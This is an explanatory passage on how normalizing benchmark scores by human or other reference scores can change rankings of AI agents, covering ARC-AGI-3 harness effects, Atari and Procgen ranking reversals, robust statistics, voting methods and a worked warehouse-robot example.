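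| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | 13.3% | 38.3% (two settings changed) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | 13.3% | 99.0% (VISTA) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 public | 40.7% | 100.0% (VISTA) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July 2026 and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score almost tripled, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

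François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted settings of this kind as long as they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his reply and compares OpenAI's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. However, the 38.3% is for the public games, while the 30.2% is from the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private ones. On the public games, Opus 5 had scored 40.7% in the official harness, slightly more than OpenAI's result.

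It isn't clear which set of games is supposed to be harder. The technical report describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did better on the public games.

Han and colleagues added the parts of their harness one at a time, and none of the parts contains the rules of any game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the official test and 47.3% when it was shown images instead of grids of numbers, though they also connected to the model differently from the official test, which may explain some of the gain. After they relaxed the limits, a continuous conversation raised the score to 65.8%, and two files for notes raised it to 70.1%. Access to every past image raised it to 94.1%, and a tool for reading exact pixel colours raised it to 99.0%.

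Much smaller changes also affect the score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction to encourage an agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, then used a simple script to tell it to continue. Mean RHAE rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its settings, and even the smallest gain exceeded the highest launch score.

ARC Prize sensibly started with a plain harness, because a high score can reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. The harness that took Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on the TR87 variant left it at 0.0% on another game, BP35. Public games are especially easy to prepare for, as ARC Prize showed with a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. The perfect public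 scores in the table are therefore weaker evidence than GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on games its developers had not seen.

### GPT-6 Astra and the human baseline

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations, much like OpenAI's two settings. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and at least 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

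ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, and that a shared interface makes comparisons fair. But for a comparison with human players, the harness that preserves a model's reasoning seems closer to equal conditions, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

With that harness and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Squaring hardly matters here, since a level finished in fewer actions than the baseline earns at least full marks either way. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to solve the games. For these frontier models, RHAE mostly measures how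 many levels they understand, and a plain count of finished levels would give similar results.

The claim that Astra *surpasses* people depends much more on the baseline. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer actions, although some restarted levels to complete them more efficiently. Han and colleagues told their models to use as few actions as possible. A person with the same instruction and a reason to follow it would probably have explored more carefully.

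In VISTA's per-game results, Opus 5 used 7,302 actions over the 25 public games, against 17,135 for the human baseline. If we halve every baseline and assume that the model is equally efficient on all levels of a game, its overall score falls from 100% to about 91%, but its score on the game bp35 falls to 39%. The overall score is therefore less sensitive to the choice of baseline than the scores on some individual games.

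The score also counts actions without counting how much money they cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt, plus the $5 for a solved game. The claim "more efficient than people" is therefore true only of actions. The designers deliberately chose to measure experience with the game rather than money, and ARC Prize publishes the cost next to the score.

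RHAE can no longer separate the best agents on the public games. Opus 5 with VISTA scores 100% on all of them, whether it uses 80% of the baseline's actions, as in bp35, or 20%, as in m0r0. Han and colleagues therefore also report total actions.

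## Which published rankings changed with the normalization?

Rankings of game-playing agents have reversed when evaluators normalized by a world record instead of a human player's score, and when they capped the normalized scores. In most of these cases, the two scores measured different things and neither ranking was wrong. The clearest misranking is in the first Atari results, where the method LSH ranked first because of a single game, although three of its four rivals beat it in most games.

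### How to recognize a misranking

Two sensible people can rank the same agents differently if one wants the highest scores and the other wants an agent that never fails badly, so a change of order doesn't show that either score was wrong. A score misranks agents when its ranking conflicts with evidence that doesn't depend on the references.

Raw scores are the easiest such evidence to get. If an agent has a higher mean normalized score than another but a lower raw score on most tasks, a minority of tasks must be outweighing the rest, and an evaluator can ask whether they should. However, counting the tasks each agent wins treats a one-point win the same as a thousand-point win.

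Watching the agents can also settle which ranking to trust, as it did for Melting Pot's Coins, and so can the evaluator's stated aim. For example, a benchmark meant to test general ability shouldn't rank an agent first just because it excels at one game.

A ranking may also reverse for reasons unrelated to reference scores. When Gordienko and colleagues added a model to HELM's results, two other models swapped places, even though they were averaging ranks, which uses no reference scores.

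### LSH and Zaxxon

For each of 55 games, Bellemare and colleagues tested whether the raw scores of each pair of their five learning methods differed significantly at the 99% level, using 30 trials per method. The last column of the table shows how LSH did against each of the other methods. The column before it shows how much Zaxxon alone adds to each method's mean when the references are the best and worst of the 37 simple baseline agents.

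| Method | Points in Zaxxon | Zaxxon's share of the mean | LSH's significant wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | 3,365 | 30.6 | – |
| BASS | 2,069 | 18.8 | 17 wins, 36 losses |
| Basic | 1,392 | 12.7 | 18 wins, 34 losses |
| RAM | 304 | 2.8 | 15 wins, 36 losses |
| DISCO | 70 | 0.6 | 33 wins, 17 losses |

DISCO was the only method that LSH beat in more games than it lost to, yet LSH had by far the highest mean normalized score, because the tiny reference range in Zaxxon inflated its score there. This hurt RAM most, since RAM beat LSH in 36 games but Zaxxon added almost nothing to its mean.

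This ranking fails the check against raw scores. It also conflicts with the aim of the benchmark, which Bellemare and colleagues built to test general competency. They warned readers about the problem and published medians next to the means.

A different reference or a different statistic would have prevented it. If the upper reference in Zaxxon had been the beginner's 820 points, LSH's normalized score on the game would have been 4.1, adding 0.07 to LSH's mean. Using the median instead of the mean would have limited Zaxxon's influence without changing the references.

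### Procgen and Dodgeball

Procgen is a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. Agents train on 200 levels of each game and then play levels drawn from the full range. Researchers usually report scores relative to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, because many newer methods build on it.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, report a mean PPO-normalized test score of 139.7 for UCB-DrAC, which trains on altered versions of the game images, and 128.3 for PLR, which chooses the levels an agent can learn most from. PPO counts as 100. The raw scores give a different impression:

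| | UCB-DrAC | PLR |
|---|---|---|
| Published PPO-normalized mean | 139.7 | 128.3 |
| Mean of the ratios between published game averages | 135.7 | 133.7 |
| The same without Dodgeball | 127.3 | 135.1 |
| Games with the higher average (one tie) | 5 | 10 |

(The second row doesn't match the first, so Raileanu and Fergus probably normalized in some other way, such as run by run. UCB-DrAC leads in both.)

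In Dodgeball, PPO averages only 1.6 points, PLR 1.8 and UCB-DrAC 4.2. Dividing by PPO's score turns UCB-DrAC's 2.4-point lead over PLR into a normalized lead of 1.5, nearly as much as PLR's normalized leads in ten other games combined (1.7). UCB-DrAC's small leads in four more games add about 0.5, which is enough to put it first. In Leaper, PLR leads by 2 points, but PPO scores 4.9, so the lead counts for only 0.41.

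Agarwal and colleagues recommend min-max scores for Procgen instead of PPO-normalized scores, with the estimated lowest and highest scores in each game as references. They recommend this because a few games dominate the mean of PPO-normalized scores, and because researchers can then include methods that don't build on PPO. They also calculated that UCB-DrAC has only a 40 to 50% chance of beating PLR in a single run on a randomly chosen game.

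Min-max scores would certainly make Dodgeball count for less than it does now. One method reached 9.1 points on the training levels, so the range must be several times PPO's 1.6. But the ranges of other games would widen too. Agarwal and colleagues plot the results under both normalizations but don't name any two methods that swap places, so their recommendation alone is not evidence that any ranking changed.

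Counting the games each method wins therefore doesn't support ranking UCB-DrAC above PLR, though the count was even less favorable to LSH's first place. Someone who wants the largest proportional gains over PPO could still defend UCB-DrAC's rank, since it more than doubles PPO's score in Dodgeball. IDAAC, the method Raileanu and Fergus introduced, is clearly first. It has the highest normalized mean, and it has the higher raw average in at least 11 of the 16 games against each of the other methods whose game scores they list.

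### Rainbow and IQN under two human references

Rainbow and IQN are improved versions of DQN. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) compared them with their own agent, DreamerV2, on 55 Atari games and summarized the same raw scores in four ways. In the table, "human" means the usual human reference, and "record" means the human world record.

| Agent | Median, human | Mean, human | Mean, record | Capped mean, record |
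|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 2.15 | 11.33 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Rainbow | 1.47 | 9.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| IQN | 1.29 | 8.85 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Rainbow is ahead of IQN in the first two columns and behind in the last two. The middle two columns matter most because they differ only in the upper reference. Replacing the usual human score with the record turned Rainbow's 3% lead into a lead of about 24% for IQN.

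However, the paper's text contradicts the table. Hafner and colleagues write that Rainbow wins only on the median and that IQN clearly wins on the other three. If the text is right, the order changed because of the switch from median to mean, not because of the references. Plots by Agarwal and colleagues fit the text somewhat better. IQN appears to have more runs than Rainbow above any human-normalized score threshold of 2 or higher, and fewer above lower thresholds. Rainbow could then lead on the mean only if a few of its scores were extremely high.

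Even if the table is right, Rainbow's lead of 0.27 on the human-normalized mean is too small to mean much. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a 95% confidence interval of 197,588 to 973,362 points for a later agent's average score in Atlantis over ten training runs. The usual human reference range for that game is about 16,200 points. Moving from the bottom of that interval to the top would change a human-normalized mean over 55 games by 0.87, about three times Rainbow's lead.

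The difference in ranking seems to reflect two standards rather than a mistake. Rainbow does better if the goal is to beat the human reference in more games, and IQN does better if the goal is to beat it by a wide margin. Hafner and colleagues prefer the capped record mean because it counts every game without letting a few very high scores dominate, and by that aim IQN belongs ahead.

Researchers still use both agents for comparison. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) lists their scores next to those of a new agent, and two of its games show how a change of reference moves the weights:

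| Agent | Beam Rider | Freeway | Mean, human | Mean, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 17,143 | 34.0 | 1.08 | 0.456 |
| IQN | 18,866 | 33.6 | 1.13 | 0.451 |

The range up to the record is 60 times the range up to the usual human score in Beam Rider, but only 1.3 times in Freeway. On the record scale, IQN's lead in Beam Rider therefore almost disappears, and Rainbow's tiny lead in Freeway puts it ahead over these two games. Switching to records has the opposite effect over all 55 games. Whether an agent gains from a stricter human reference depends on which games it is strong in.

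Hafner and colleagues' experiments with parts of DreamerV2 removed contain another apparent reversal. Without layer normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a neural network on a stable scale, the human-normalized mean falls from 11.33 to 5.95 but the record-normalized mean rises from 0.36 to 0.38. The reversal may be due to a copying error. The complete agent in that experiment was an earlier version that scored lower than the later one on the other three summaries, yet both versions have a reported human-normalized mean of 11.33.

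Changing the reference often doesn't change the order. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 leads MuZero on all four summaries. The order could have reversed, because neither agent scores higher in every game. In the first 16 games alphabetically, from Alien to Crazy Climber, DreamerV3 scores higher in eight, MuZero scores higher in seven, and they tie in Boxing.

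### MuZero and GDI-H³

Rankings by median can reverse too. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) reports a mean human-normalized score of 96.2 and a median of 11.5 for its agent GDI-H³. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list MuZero with a mean of 56.6 and a median of 23.8. With the usual human reference, MuZero therefore has the higher median, although GDI-H³ has the higher mean. Fan adds that MuZero loses its median lead when world records replace that reference.

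In a mean, new references change how much each game counts. In a median, they change which game ends up in the middle. Suppose two agents play three games where the range up to the record is 10, 100 and 20 times the range up to the usual human score:

| Agent and reference | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, human | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Y, human | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| X, record | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
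| Y, record | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

X ranks first when scores are normalized by the usual human reference, and Y ranks first when they are normalized by the record. X still scores higher in games 2 and 3, so it wins more games even though Y has the higher median on the record scale. This doesn't show whether the same is true of GDI-H³ and MuZero.

The reversal also doesn't show whether GDI-H³ or MuZero is the better agent. Fan argues for world records as the reference and helped develop GDI-H³, which does better by that standard. But GDI-H³ trained on 200 million frames, a hundredth of the 20 billion that Hafner and colleagues list for the full version of MuZero, and none of the four summaries takes that difference into account.

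### MuZero and Agent57

Agent57 did not have the highest mean human-normalized score when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced it. The table gives scores over 57 games for Agent57, MuZero, and R2D2 and NGU, two agents that Agent57 builds on. The last column is the 5th percentile, which shows how each agent does in its worst games.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Capped mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
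| MuZero | 56.6 | 23.8 | 0.90 | 0.0003 |
| Agent57 | 47.7 | 19.3 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| R2D2 | 46.2 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| NGU | 34.2 | 13.6 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

MuZero ranks first on the mean and the median but last on the capped mean. NGU goes from last to second. The lower and upper references are the same in every column, so the choice of summary statistic caused the reversal.

The scores in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, show how this happened. In Assault, MuZero beat random play by 277 times as much as the human reference did. This adds 4.9 to its mean, more than half of its lead of 9.0 over Agent57. With scores capped at 1, Assault counts no more than any other game that MuZero plays at human level. The capped mean therefore depends only on the six games in which MuZero doesn't beat the human reference. That mean is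 0.90, so MuZero lost about 5.7 of the 6 points available in those games. In Venture, for example, it did no better than random play.

Two errors or inconsistencies in the published numbers don't change the ranking. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give MuZero's score in Beam Rider as 27,469%, but its raw score of 454,994 points normalizes to 2,745%. If the larger number went into the mean, correcting it would lower MuZero's mean from 56.6 to 52.3, still ahead of Agent57's. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* gives MuZero's capped mean as 0.87 instead of 0.90. Six games below the cap can't lower the mean to 0.87 if negative scores count as 0, so the later calculation presumably kept them negative.

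MuZero has a higher raw score than Agent57 in all five games for which Agent57's points and record-normalized scores appeared earlier (Alien, Assault, Atlantis, Berzerk and Bowling), so these scores give no evidence that the mean misranked the two agents. Five games are a small sample, but the percentiles also suggest that MuZero's advantage isn't limited to a few outliers. Its 40th percentile is 11.7, against 10.9 for Agent57, though Agent57 is ahead at the 30th percentile and below.

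Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted an agent that performs reasonably in every game, and chose the capped mean to emphasize games below the human reference more. Agent57 deserves first place by that standard. Someone who could pick a different agent for each game would care little about MuZero's six failures and might well prefer its higher scores in other games.

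## What should evaluators report so that readers can detect these errors?

Evaluators should publish the raw score of every run on every task along with both references, and say whether the ranking changes under other reasonable references. Robust statistics limit the influence of a few extreme scores, and rank-based methods don't need a common scale. But readers can't use either to determine whether a reference was well chosen or how much a difference matters.

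### Robust averages

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean (IQM) with the optimality gap. The IQM is the mean of the middle half of the scores, pooled across all runs on all tasks. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall below a target, usually 1.

Suppose an agent has one run on each of eight tasks, with normalized scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.2, 2 and 12. The IQM averages the four scores from 0.4 to 1.2.

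| Scores | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.11 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 12 becomes 120 | 15.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 becomes 0 | 2.06 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0 becomes −5 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| All reference ranges halved | 4.23 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the best score by ten changes only the mean. If the agent fails on a task where it used to score 0.4, the interquartile mean (IQM) falls but the median doesn't. A much lower score on the worst task more than doubles the optimality gap but leaves the IQM and median unchanged.

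None of these statistics corrects for a bad reference, because evaluators normalize the scores before summarizing them. If a weaker human reference halves every range, the same play can go from below human level to above it on both the median and the IQM. If only some ranges shrink, two agents can also swap ranks, because the references affect which scores the IQM drops. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each method's IQM return by the highest IQM of any compared method on that task, so its robust summary depends on which methods are compared.

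Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now recommend the IQM, but recent papers show what it hides. *R2R2* (2026), which presents a training method that reuses past experience intensively, reports a much larger lead over older methods on the mean than on the IQM. It attributes the difference to the older methods sometimes collapsing, in runs that the IQM drops. In *SUN* (2026), a study of how agents explore, one version of the new method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median on a measure of how much of each task the agents explored. That version collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. Readers can see these discrepancies because both papers report several statistics.

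Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) object in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the IQM removes whole tasks as well as outlier runs. Scores often differ more between games than between runs of one game. On 26 Atari games, four earlier agents averaged 6.35 in Boxing and 5.33 in Krull, but 0.014 in Seaquest and 0.032 in Private Eye. An IQM of such scores mostly excludes these four games, however many runs evaluators add.

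Their example is DIAMOND, an agent that had the highest mean human-normalized score, 1.46. On the 13 games where the four earlier agents had done worst relative to people, it scored lower than any other agent in the comparison. Lim and colleagues propose the harmonic mean of an agent's average on those 13 games and its average on the other 13:

2 × (average on easy half) × (average on hard half) / (sum of the two averages)

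An agent that averages 10 on one half and 1 on the other scores 1.82, while one that averages 5.5 on both scores 5.5, although their ordinary means are equal. The measure therefore exposes agents with uneven results. But the split into halves is based on four particular agents' results, the scale still depends on the human references, and the agent that ranks first on the new measure is the one Lim and colleagues introduce. Reporting the two averages separately would give readers the same warning without a new formula.

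### Score distributions and intervals

Readers can get most of these statistics from Agarwal and colleagues' plots, which show the share of runs above each score. The median is the score where the curve crosses one half, and if no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve. If one agent's curve is never below another's, the first agent is at least as good by mean, median, IQM and optimality gap.

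An agent whose curve is never below another's may still score lower on some tasks. Suppose agent A scores 0.2 and 0.9 on two tasks and agent B scores 0.8 and 0.1. A's curve is never below B's, even though B does better on the first task, because the plot doesn't record which score came from which task. If a different reference halves the range of the first task, A's scores become 0.4 and 0.9, B's become 1.6 and 0.1, and the curves cross.

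Confidence intervals deal with luck in training. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which works as follows for N runs per task:

1. For each task, draw N of its runs at random, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the summary, such as the IQM, from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In their tests, such intervals were reliable with about ten runs per task but too narrow with three. When they inflated one agent's scores, the median needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The IQM needed far fewer. More runs take a lot of computing time, since five runs on each of 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one GPU.

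An interval of this kind shows how much the score might vary across new runs on the same tasks with the same references. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the tasks, the intervals became much wider. In both cases the human reference is a fixed number, even if it came from one tester. Evaluators with scores from several people could resample those too, so that the interval reflects some of the uncertainty in the reference.

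The bootstrap also misses uncertainty from tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that learn from recorded data. On 49 datasets, one method, IQL, ranked below another, BCQ, with settings based on the original papers, but above it after thorough tuning, on both the IQM and the optimality gap.

Omi and colleagues also state that their lower reference is the average return of 100 random runs and their upper reference is the average return in the recorded data. A score of 1 is therefore easier to reach when a weak policy produced the data. Because they release the score of every trained policy, anyone who prefers another upper reference can recalculate the results.

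### Performance percentiles

Jordan and colleagues score a return by the share of another algorithm's runs that did no better, rather than by its position on a straight line between two reference scores. For example, if the other algorithm's ten runs on a task earned 0 six times and 90, 95, 98 and 100 once each, a return of 50 would score 0.6.

| Return | Share of reference runs at or below it |
|---|---|
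| 10 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 0.6 |
| 92 | 0.7 |
| 99 | 0.9 |

A rise in return from 10 to 80 adds nothing to the percentile, while a rise from 92 to 99 adds 0.2. Jordan and colleagues interpret the percentile as difficulty, meaning how lucky the reference algorithm would have to be to do that well. An algorithm's percentile on a task is the average of its percentiles over many runs. Any transformation that keeps all the returns in the same order, such as taking logarithms, leaves the percentile unchanged. However, the percentile doesn't show how much return was gained. If the returns were dollars, the 70-dollar gain from 10 to 80 would not appear in the results.

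The weights come from an imaginary game in which one player chooses an algorithm, aiming for a high percentile, and the opponent chooses a task and a reference algorithm to make that percentile low. A procedure called α-Rank models the players as they keep switching to better choices. The weight of each pair of task and reference algorithm is how often the opponent chooses it. Each algorithm's final score is the weighted average of its percentiles.

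This protects against the very weak algorithm that distorts min-max scores. Every other algorithm would get a percentile near 1 against it, so the opponent has little reason to choose it as a reference. But the result still depends on which algorithms are included, because they determine both the reference distributions and the weights. A strong new algorithm could get a large weight as a reference and change all the scores.

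The method also needs a lot of data. Jordan and colleagues ran 11 algorithms 10,000 times on each of 15 small tasks, and could say with 95% confidence only that two of them were better than the other nine. They recommend at least 1,000 runs per task, which is impractical for most large benchmarks. Each run draws the algorithm's settings at random, so the scores, unlike tuned results, penalize algorithms that work only after careful tuning.

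### Wins and votes

Rank-based methods compare agents only within a task, so they need no reference scores. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that its agent, MeanQ-BBF, beat an agent called BBF on 15 of 26 Atari games and a larger version of BBF on 19. A sign test, the simplest paired test, gives the probability of doing at least this well by chance. If each game were a coin toss, MeanQ-BBF would win 15 or more about 28% of the time, but 19 or more less than 2% of the time. Only the comparison with the larger version is therefore good evidence that MeanQ-BBF is better.

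When there are several runs per task, evaluators can report the probability of improvement. They compare every run of agent X with every run of agent Y on the same task, count the share that X wins (a tie counts as half), and average over tasks. Unlike a win rate against the whole field, the result doesn't depend on any third agent. But like a win rate, it ignores the size of each win, so evaluators should report a normalized mean next to it. In Zou and colleagues' results, the two leading research agents are almost level on both kinds of measure, with win rates of 58.5% and 57.4%.

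Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat tasks as voters, as Zhang and Hardt do, and combine the tasks' rankings with a voting rule. They applied nine rules to eight agents on 54 Atari games. Rainbow came first under all nine, and only one agent, A3C, moved relative to the others:

| Voting rule | What it rewards | A3C's place |
|---|---|---|
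| Plurality | First places | 2 |
| Single transferable vote | First places, after removing the weakest agents one by one | 3 |
| Approval | Places in the top three | 4 |
| Borda | Number of agents beaten, added up over games | 5 |
| Copeland | Number of rivals beaten on most games | 5 |

A3C won many games outright and did poorly in others. A mean of normalized scores would not have made this obvious, so voting is a useful check even for evaluators who prefer means.

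An evaluator who chooses a rule also chooses which properties to give up. They might want an agent that beats each rival on most tasks to come first, and an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks to win on the combined set. No rule that always names a definite winner can guarantee both. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which guarantee both by giving each agent a probability of winning, and which aren't affected by near-copies of an agent. They acknowledge that all of these rules discard the size of the scores.

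Elo ratings, which were developed for chess and are also used to rank language models, change when copies of an agent are added to the pool. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the Elo ratings of A and C imply that A beats C only 63% of the time.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, a way of weighting tasks so that adding copies of an agent or a task makes no difference. It uses a game in which one player chooses agents and the other chooses the tasks that are hardest for them. The tasks get the weights that the second player uses at equilibrium, when neither player can gain by switching. When the method was applied to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human reference tied for first place, whereas ordinary averages had suggested that some agents were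 better than people.

Nash averaging shares some aims with rank-based methods, but it needs scores on a common scale, so Balduzzi and colleagues first converted them to min-max scores. Lanctot and colleagues point out that without this step, Skiing would get all the weight on Atari because its scores are below −10,000. Even with it, their own test on eight agents put all the weight on four of 54 games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. After they added a random agent and a human, the four games were Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that the method depends on the agents it is given and doesn't let users control the weights.

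A more recent study seems to favour ranks over averages. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that update a ranking after each new comparison of two agents on a task. On simulated results based on eight players' Atari scores, averaging min-max scores had a mean ranking error of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method, which fits ratings so that they contradict as few comparisons as possible, had an error of 0.008. But averaging was among the best methods on artificial data with similar score ranges on every task.

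The Atari result is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody knows the true ranking of those players, so the study used as the reference the ranking that disagrees least with those on individual games. That standard favors methods that count wins. The test shows that averages and ranks can order the players very differently on Atari, but not which ordering a user should prefer.

### A procedure on a small example

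Suppose a company compares three warehouse robots, A, B and C. It trains each one five times and publishes its mean score, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets, alongside every reference score the company might use.

| | Picking (items per hour) | Packing (boxes per hour) | Loading (pallets per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 (66–70) | 42 (40–44) | 14 (13–15) |
| B | 84 (36–97) | 30 (29–31) | 15 (13–17) |
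| C | 60 (58–62) | 26 (25–27) | 12 (11–13) |
| Old robot | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Current robot | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| Ordinary worker | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Best worker | 120 | 130 | 25 |

A table like this for 57 tasks belongs in a data file, along with the individual runs. Publishing the file takes almost no extra work because the evaluators already have the numbers.

Next, the company checks whether any robot is at least as good as another on every task. A and B both have higher means than C on all three tasks, so no choice of references can put C ahead of either on a mean normalized score. A has a higher mean than B on at least one task, and B has a higher mean than A on at least one other, so their order may depend on the references.

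The company then recalculates the mean scores under several references that it could defend, ideally ones it chose before seeing the results:

| What counts as 0 and 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot and ordinary worker | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Old robot and best worker | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Current robot and ordinary worker | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

A leads under one pair of references and B under two. This count doesn't tell readers much, since the company could easily have listed other pairs. How each pair weights the tasks is more useful. With the old robot and the ordinary worker as references, one packed box counts as much as two picked items, but with the old robot and the best worker, it counts as much as 0.83 items. With the current robot and the ordinary worker, A's lead in packing and B's lead in picking cancel exactly, so B comes first only because it loads one more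 pallet a day.

The spread of the runs shows that the one-pallet difference between A and B means little, since A's runs range from 13 to 15 and B's from 13 to 17. It also reveals that one of B's five picking runs reached only 36 items an hour, worse than any run of C, while the other four reached 95 to 97. Five runs are too few to say how often this happens, because one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 70%.

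The company reports harms separately and in their own units. A breaks 12 of every 1,000 items it handles, B breaks 3 and C breaks 14. No robot injured anyone in 200 hours of testing. The company should publish the number of hours too, because 200 hours without an injury can't rule out a rate of one injury every 67 hours.

A is better than C on every check. It has higher output on all three tasks, its worst run is never below C's best, and it breaks fewer items. B is better than C on average under any of the references, but a buyer who can't test a newly trained robot before using it might still prefer C for picking.

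The company can't say whether A or B is better without knowing what the work is worth. If we ignore breakages and the extra pallet, A is better when a packed box is worth more than 1.33 picked items. If the company can test each trained robot and discard the failures, B's average in picking rises to 96, and A is better only when a box is worth more than 2.33 items.
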